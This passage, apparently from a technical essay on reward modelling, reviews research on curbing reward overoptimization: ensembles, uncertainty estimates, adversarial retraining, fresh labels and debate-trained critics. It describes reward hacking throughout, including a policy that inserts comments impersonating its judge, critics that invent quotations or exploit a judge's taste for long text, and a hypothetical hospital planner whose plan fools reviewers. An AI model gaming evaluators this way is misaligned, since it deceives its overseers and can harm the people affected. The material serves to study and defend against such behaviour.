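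An ensemble compensates for the limits of pretraining, and it takes less compute than pretraining a larger model because the developer fine-tunes the same base model several times. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, ensembles added to the gains from larger reward models.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Keeping several large reward models in memory during training is expensive. In 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a method that needs only one. It takes the vector e that the network passes to its scalar head and measures how well the preference data covers the direction of that vector. The uncertainty is proportional to

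√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M is the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a multiple of the identity matrix so that M has an inverse.

Suppose, for example, that the vectors are two-dimensional, 99 responses in the preference data have the vector (1, 0), three have (0, 1), and the multiple of the identity matrix is 1. Then M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with the vector (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of √(1/4) = 0.5. The second is five times as uncertain because far fewer responses in the data have its vector.

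This remedy depends heavily on pretraining. Zhang and colleagues justify it by arguing that a large pretrained model's internal representations generalize well to new inputs, and that the scalar head is the unreliable part because it learns only from preference data. The formula measures distance from the data as the network represents it. If the network represents the referral plan in nearly the same way as an honest plan to improve referrals, and the data contains many such honest plans, the formula will give a low uncertainty for both.

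In tests with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the uncertainty rose as the two models' scores diverged during training. It tracked this gap about as well as an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models did. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, which needs roughly as much memory as the single 7-billion-parameter model, did much worse. On summaries, its disagreement tended to fall as the gap grew.

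Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid rejecting too much. Their training method looks for the scalar head, among those plausible given the data, that is worst for the policy's responses as a whole. It compares those responses with reference answers known to be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than lowering each response's score by its own uncertainty.

GPT-4 and human labellers preferred the resulting summaries 75% of the time and those from ordinary training 18% of the time, and the rest were ties. For dialogue, the figures were 31% and 20%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the uneven quality of the dialogue reference answers. A developer who wants a novel plan may have no good reference answer.

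*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles and a close relative of the lightweight method. It counts a verdict as confident if the plausible ranges of the two responses' scores don't overlap, then credits confident correct verdicts and penalizes confident wrong ones. No method was best throughout, and the choice and size of the starting model affected the results most.

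In *RewardUQ*, methods that left the starting model unchanged did far better on models that had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs than on ordinary Qwen3 models. Broad pretraining alone evidently didn't produce representations good enough for these methods. Increasing model size also brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models' greater overconfidence. It didn't test any of the methods in reinforcement learning, where training would reward the policy for finding confident errors.

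### Training on the cases where reward models disagree

Disagreement can also help a developer find errors and correct them. Bukharin and colleagues trained an adversarial policy to produce responses that one reward model, the target, rates highly and a second rates poorly. After putting both scores on a common scale, they rewarded the policy with

target's score − λ × second model's score,

with λ usually above 1. The target's score also had to exceed its average for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt.

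The weight λ steers the search towards bad responses. Suppose the two reward models score one response at 4 and 2, and another at 1 and −1. They disagree by 2 in both cases, but the first response is probably good, since both models score it highly. With λ = 1.5, the first response gets a reward of 4 − 1.5 × 2 = 1 and the second gets 1 − 1.5 × (−1) = 2.5, so the policy learns to write responses like the second.

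This attack worked more than 80% of the time on three leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. Some of the overrated responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Here too, the base models had surely learned what normal prose looks like, but that knowledge didn't determine the scores.

Ordinary optimisation reached such errors much less often. In a test with a gold reward, the adversarial policy fooled the target on every test prompt, while a policy trained against the target for three times as long as was useful fooled it on about 8%.

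To correct the errors, Bukharin and colleagues paired each overrated response with a better-than-average ordinary response and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models before reward hacking appeared.

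No person labels the new pairs, which saves money but makes the method depend on the second reward model. If both models overrate the referral plan, the search won't find it. If the target model correctly scores an unusual plan highly and the second model doesn't, the method can label the good plan as the worse one and train the target model to score it low. Bukharin and colleagues tested responses to chat prompts, so we don't know how often this would happen with plans.

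The failure of one attack doesn't rule out others, as Lyu and colleagues' experiments with patched judges showed. Adversarial training corrects particular errors left by pretraining and fine-tuning, and its benefit depends on how many other errors the policy can still reach.

### Fresh labels during training

A developer can also stop training from time to time, have people compare the policy's latest responses, and train a new reward model on the results. The preference data then follows the policy into unfamiliar territory. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds

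(d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k))

to the gold reward. Adding up the k rounds gives

d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single round would give. With the earlier invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a single round reaches its peak gain of 0.74 at a distance of 7.4. Over the same distance, two rounds would give 1.25, four would give 1.76 and eight would give 2.28. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, while the labelling work roughly doubles.

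The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds add up. Later rounds might be harder, because the obvious improvements have already been made and annotators have more trouble telling two good answers apart. The formula also fails for very short distances, so the benefit can't keep growing as the rounds get shorter. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to future work.

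Because the extra reward is proportional to β, fresh labels help most when the reward model is least robust. A reward model whose pretraining had made β zero would gain nothing from them. Fresh labels don't reduce the losses from noise that Gao and colleagues associate with α, or correct mistakes that the annotators keep making. For example, Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Asking the same people again from the same camera angle wouldn't have helped.

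The estimate describes a policy that drifts gradually, so people can label its new responses before it has drifted far. Jenner's planner might instead switch in one step from ordinary behaviour to a plan unlike anything people have labelled, and carry it out before people can provide a corrective label.

The strength of Jenner's objection depends on what people get to label. If the hospital's AI system can only submit written plans, a manager can reject stricter referral rules before any patient loses a place on the list. If the system runs the booking software itself, the first evidence of a problem may be patients who fall ill months later, though the hospital could still restore the old rules then. The objection is strongest for irreversible harm.

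Reviewing every plan in advance would make the reward model unnecessary, so a developer might send people only the plans on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. This would reject fewer good novel plans than scoring them low would. However, it would still let through any plan that all the models confidently overrate. A manager might also approve such a plan after reading only about a "referral quality standard".

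### Training a critic alongside the policy

Debate deals with this last problem by giving the evaluator an argument against each output. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The judge never received the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

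The same policy model solved a problem as the generator, then wrote a short critique of the solution as the critic. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes were favourable, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25, so the critic gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. A baseline policy was trained with the same judge but no critic.

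The baseline policy soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, and it began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained such comments. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the policy kept its accuracy.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
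|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

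Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. But the limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

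Even with the limits, the critic was biased. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it almost stopped doing so because it was rewarded more for objecting. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing lengthy reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, letting the generator reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections.

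Debate makes up for a judge's limited ability by drawing on what the policy knows. In the hospital example, a critic could point out that specialists would see no more patients than before and ask what happened to the 3,600 missing referrals. The judge would only have to check the arithmetic, which is much easier than noticing the problem unaided. But if the generator replied that most of those patients had never needed a specialist, the judge might have no way to tell who was right. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments could be much harder to recognise outside mathematics.

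Debate also depends on pretraining, which has to give the critic enough knowledge to find the flaw and the judge enough to recognise a sound objection. In this experiment, the generator and the critic were the same model, and the judge had a similar design and similar training data. If all three had learned the same misconception, the critic would probably have missed the error in a solution that relied on it.
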